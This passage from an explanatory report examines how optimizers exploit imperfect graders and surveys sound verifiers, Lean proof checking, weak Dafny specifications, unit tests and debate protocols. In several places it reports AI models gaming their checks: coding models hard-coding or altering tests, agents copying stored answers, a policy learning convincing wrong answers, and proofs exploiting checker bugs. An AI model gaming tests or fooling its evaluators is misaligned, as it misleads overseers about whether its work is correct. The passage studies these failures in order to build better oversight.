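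But limits strict enough to give a strong guarantee are far tighter than those in ordinary training. In the PPO runs described earlier, true quality peaked at a KL divergence of 27, which corresponds to a typical density ratio of about 500 billion. Capping that ratio at 100 would have ruled out most of what the policy wrote, including its real improvements. Repeated training also loosens a cap. If developers cap the ratio at ten in each round and use the result as the next base policy, the ratio to the original policy can reach 1,000 after three rounds.

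### Should an agent aim for a high score at all?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that these defences try to repair a bad design, in which an actor's goal is to find the plan that a grader scores highest. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor's goal is a high estimate, and producing diamonds is only a means to that. The actor therefore has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and making the grader harder to fool only sets the two against each other.

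Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever their mother would judge to be hard work, so the second child gains from deceiving her. The first child can also make mistakes, such as choosing a bad study method, but has no reason to seek them out. Turner estimates a roughly 95% chance that developers will fail to build a grader that is secure against an equally capable actor.

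This argument is about what an agent is trying to do, not about using an evaluator in training. A reward changes the policy's parameters, but the resulting policy need not have high reward as its goal. Best-of-N does choose the answer with the highest score, but the base policy wrote those answers without necessarily trying to fool the evaluator. Turner also accepts that the danger is modest when an agent can choose only among a few simple actions.

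One reply is that some tasks require optimizing a learned measure of success. If nobody can demonstrate a good solution and no program can check one, developers need some evaluator to measure progress. Turner proposes making the agent care about the task itself, but it is unclear how to do this reliably, and the training would probably involve imperfect evaluations too. Zhou's policy learned to write convincing wrong answers because training reinforced them, whether or not the policy had any goal concerning the judge. Developers would therefore still need a good evaluator even if they avoided the design Turner criticizes.

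Still, the distinction matters more as policies become able to reason about how they will be graded. The contract-review agents that copied stored answers behaved much like the actor in Turner's argument.

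## Evaluators that are reliable on every input

Quantilizers and similar limits hold back good outputs along with bad ones. A sound evaluator never accepts a bad output, so developers could search against it for any length of time without these limits. Such evaluators exist for some tasks.

### Soundness and completeness

The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that an answer is correct. The verifier is a fast algorithm that may make random choices. The prover can have unlimited computing power, know the verifier's code and lie. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, require two things of a verifier:

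- Soundness: if an answer is wrong, the verifier accepts it with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.
- Completeness: if an answer is correct, an honest prover can always get the verifier to accept it.

The number s is the soundness error. Both conditions apply to every problem and every answer, so, unlike calibration, they don't depend on where the answers come from.

A sound checker can be badly calibrated. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a checker gives 1 to half of the correct ones and 0 to everything else. Of the 70 answers scoring 0, 30 are correct, so the ECE is 0.30, far worse than the three-score judge's 0.08. But if the checker gives 0 to every possible wrong answer, no amount of search can make it accept one. If 30% of the sampled answers to a problem score 1, as in this example, best-of-10 finds an accepted answer 97% of the time, and that answer is always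 correct. By contrast, the judge that overrated one output in a thousand was almost perfectly calibrated but unsafe under heavy search.

A sound checker meets the first requirement for a safe target under any policy, because its score never overstates quality. It doesn't fully meet the second. Training could raise the share of accepted answers from 30% to 50% while making every rejected answer wrong, which would lower accuracy from 60% to 50%. But accuracy can't be lower than the share accepted, so it must rise again if acceptance keeps rising. More generally, Amit and colleagues show that if a verifier accepts a share β of a model's answers, at least a share β − s of all its answers are correct. A verifier with a small s could not produce the large gap that Zhou measured between pass rate and accuracy.

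If s is above zero, a search that makes N attempts can fool the verifier with probability at most N·s. This resembles the N × ECE bound for best-of-N, but s is much easier to reduce. Running the verifier k times with fresh random choices, and requiring it to accept every time, lowers the error to s^k. With s = 0.5 and k = 80, a trillion attempts have only about a one in a trillion chance of success. Repeating a language-model judge doesn't help in this way, because an answer that exploits one of its weaknesses can fool it every time.

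### Why search can't persuade a proof checker

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a checker designed to have a soundness error of zero. Each step of a Lean proof has to follow from earlier steps by a rule from a fixed list. For example, one rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A small core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Since the rules lead only from true statements to true statements, the last line of an accepted proof is true.

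This reasoning holds no matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it. A confident tone or polished layout has no effect on the kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they produce, and they have to try again. The drawback is that a true statement gets no credit until someone has written out a complete proof.

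Proof checkers have now checked the results of very large searches. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the equations of fluid flow. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in finite time under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which gave them many chances to make a convincing mistake. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the argument in Lean and verify it, so the agents didn't spend their 88 hours optimizing directly against the checker.

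Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a search that optimized against the checker throughout. The company's model Claude spent 11 days writing a proof of the theorem in Lean. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Suppose an ordinary judge, rather than Lean, had checked those theorems and accepted one wrong proof in 1,000. If Claude had submitted just one wrong proof of each theorem, the judge would have accepted about 30, any one of which could have invalidated the final result.

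But a checker is a program, and a bug can make it unsound. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The release notes of Lean (2026) add that nanoda, an independent checker, didn't have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both Lean's bug and a different bug in nanoda, so even requiring both checkers to accept would not have been safe.

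AI models are also helping find such bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find another kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed a week earlier. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean seemed to accept because of a bug outside the kernel. The security company found this bug while using GPT-5.6.

Bugs like these are easier to deal with than a judge's weaknesses. The Lean developers fixed the Collatz bug an hour after receiving the report, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired version. But tests alone can't establish that no bugs remain. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* lists an experimental checker that accepted 100 of 102 valid test cases and rejected all 49 invalid ones, but an attacker would look for an invalid proof outside the test set that the checker accepts.

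### Models that prove their answers

Some tasks need only a simple verifier that a person can write by hand. Amit and colleagues train a model to give an answer and then prove it to such a verifier. The verifier queries the model for a fixed number of rounds, the model replies each time, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier's soundness holds for every input, while the model's success at proving its answers is an average over inputs. On an unusual input, the model may fail to prove its answer, but it can prove a wrong one only with probability s.

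In their experiment, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The proof was a pair of whole numbers, a and b, which could be negative, and the verifier needed no queries. By a classical theorem, y is the greatest common divisor of x₁ and x₂ if it divides both and

a·x₁ + b·x₂ = y.

Any common divisor of x₁ and x₂ also divides ax₁ + bx₂, which equals y, so it can't be larger than y. For 12 and 18, the answer 6 passes with a = −1 and b = 1. The wrong answer 3 divides both numbers, but it has no proof, because 12a + 18b is always a multiple of 6. The soundness error is therefore zero.

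The researchers trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, in several ways. Transcript learning imitates proofs that the verifier accepts, and an annotated version also shows the model intermediate steps of the calculation. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and training reinforces the accepted ones. The table shows results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

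| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was the most accurate, but its user can't tell which 0.2% of the answers are wrong. Of the last model's answers, 96% have an accepted proof, so they are certain to be correct. The other 4% need another check, though about two-thirds of them are also correct.

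Learning from verifier feedback took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for learning from transcripts. The feedback reinforces only proofs that the verifier accepts, so a model that never produces one has nothing to learn from. Each task also needs its own verifier and, with the methods so far, a separately trained model. The approach requires precisely defined problems, but in theory it could cover a very wide range of them, since every decision problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof.

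### A proof of the wrong statement

A sound checker accepts only outputs that meet the stated specification. If Y means "does what the user wanted" rather than "meets the specification", the checker may still accept many bad outputs, and an optimizer can search for them.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how strong and how narrow such guarantees can be. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries with automatically generated inputs, yet Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*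 (2026) reports that they apply to every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far more than any set of tests could cover.

But these proofs show only that the tested programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on a mathematical model of one kind of computer. A library could meet these conditions and still return wrong results.

A verifier can prove a much weaker property than the word "verified" suggests. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studied programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can attach a postcondition, a statement about a function's result, and the verifier accepts the function only if it can prove that the statement always holds. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method in which a language model writes Dafny programs for short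 coding tasks. On the HumanEval benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these programs, the verifier had proved, for example, that the program eventually stops, but not that its result is right.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. This figure may understate how many had a useful postcondition, because the test checked only for the reference, not for what the postcondition meant. The 99.1% figure was a poor measure of correctness, but the model wasn't exploiting the verifier, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition.

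An optimizer could exploit a weak specification. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only a result of at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. The verifier correctly accepts this program. A policy that writes its own specification can pass even more easily, by stating something trivial and proving it.

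Careful specifications reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Vempaty and colleagues' system, every verified component had a postcondition tied to a specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are a likely cause, though faulty tests or errors in translating the programs from Dafny to Rust could also cause these failures.

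Failures can also come from code that the proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with proofs about how it compresses and decompresses data. The program ran out of memory and crashed on a 156-byte file whose header gave the size of its contents as several exabytes, because nobody had verified the code that reads the header.

Most goals can't be given to a proof checker because they have no formal definition. Nobody has formally defined a helpful answer or a fair summary, for example. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, rejects the idea that formal methods will permanently solve the problems of AI-written software, because a property has to be specified before it can be verified.

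### What unit tests can guarantee

A unit test specifies a task by example, running a program on a chosen input and comparing the result with the correct one. A good set of tests is complete, meaning it accepts every correct program, but it also accepts a program that only stores the expected results. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe coding models that wrote special cases for the tests they could see, or changed the tests, instead of solving the task.

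Keeping the tests hidden makes this harder, and drawing them at random after the program is finished gives a statistical guarantee. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.003% chance of passing 100 such tests, even if its author was trying to cheat. Fresh random tests are therefore nearly sound for the weaker specification that the program is right on at least 90% of inputs. But a program that fails on one input in a million passes all 100 tests 99.99% of the time, and a determined attacker may find that input. The method also requires a trusted way to compute or check the right result for any input.

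### Debate and prover–verifier training

For goals without a formal specification, researchers have kept the structure of an interactive proof but replaced the hand-written verifier with a person or a language model. In debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each model for its intermediate result at the halfway point. If the results match, the error is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. About 20 questions like this narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check without following the rest.

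Theorists have proved strong guarantees for formal versions of this idea. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes the conditions in earlier work on debate by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, which require an honest prover to succeed against every opponent and a cheating prover to fail, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and uses interactive proofs instead. The honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The soundness error can be made as small as desired.

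A harder case arises when a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many parts that neither side can find the faulty one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give a protocol in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent. The result requires the argument to be stable, roughly meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion.

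The proofs also need a judge that gets each small check right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. People and language models make errors. If a judge errs on one step in 1,000, it would misjudge about 1,000 steps in a million-step calculation, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to one of them. The judge's average accuracy then matters little, as with an evaluator's ECE under heavy selection.

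*Trust but Verify* (2026) tested a related method in which one language model, the verifier, questions another about its answer, with no extra training for either. In theory, a false claim survives T rounds of questioning with probability at most q^T, where q is the highest chance of surviving any one round. With q = 0.5 and ten rounds, that is about 0.1%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts were close to chance, and the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed. If a verifier lacks the knowledge to notice an error, more rounds of questioning probably won't help.

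Prover–verifier training tries to improve the verifier and the prover together. In a version by Kirchner and colleagues, one prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, another learns to write wrong solutions that it accepts, and the verifier learns to tell them apart. Amit and colleagues credit this work with making models' outputs easier for people to follow. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day study learned verifiers and ask when an equilibrium of such a game, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, is a valid proof system. However, training may stop well short of an equilibrium. As with other adversarial training, a verifier that succeeds against the provers seen so far may still be fooled by a better one.

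Under a strong assumption, a learned verifier can be sound, meaning that it accepts no wrong proof. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies how to learn such a verifier from correct proofs alone. In the simplest case, the developer has a finite list of candidate verifiers and knows that one of them is perfect. The developer discards every candidate that rejects a known correct proof, then accepts a new proof only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect verifier is never discarded, so no wrong proof can pass, and more examples only reduce the number of correct proofs rejected. As with Bengio and colleagues' filter, the guarantee holds only if the right candidate is on the list, which nobody can check for a large neural network.

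A narrower guarantee may be more practical. For example, Zhou's judge solves each problem before judging an answer to it, and its guarantee holds for every answer a policy could write. However, the judge's own error rate is still an average over problems.
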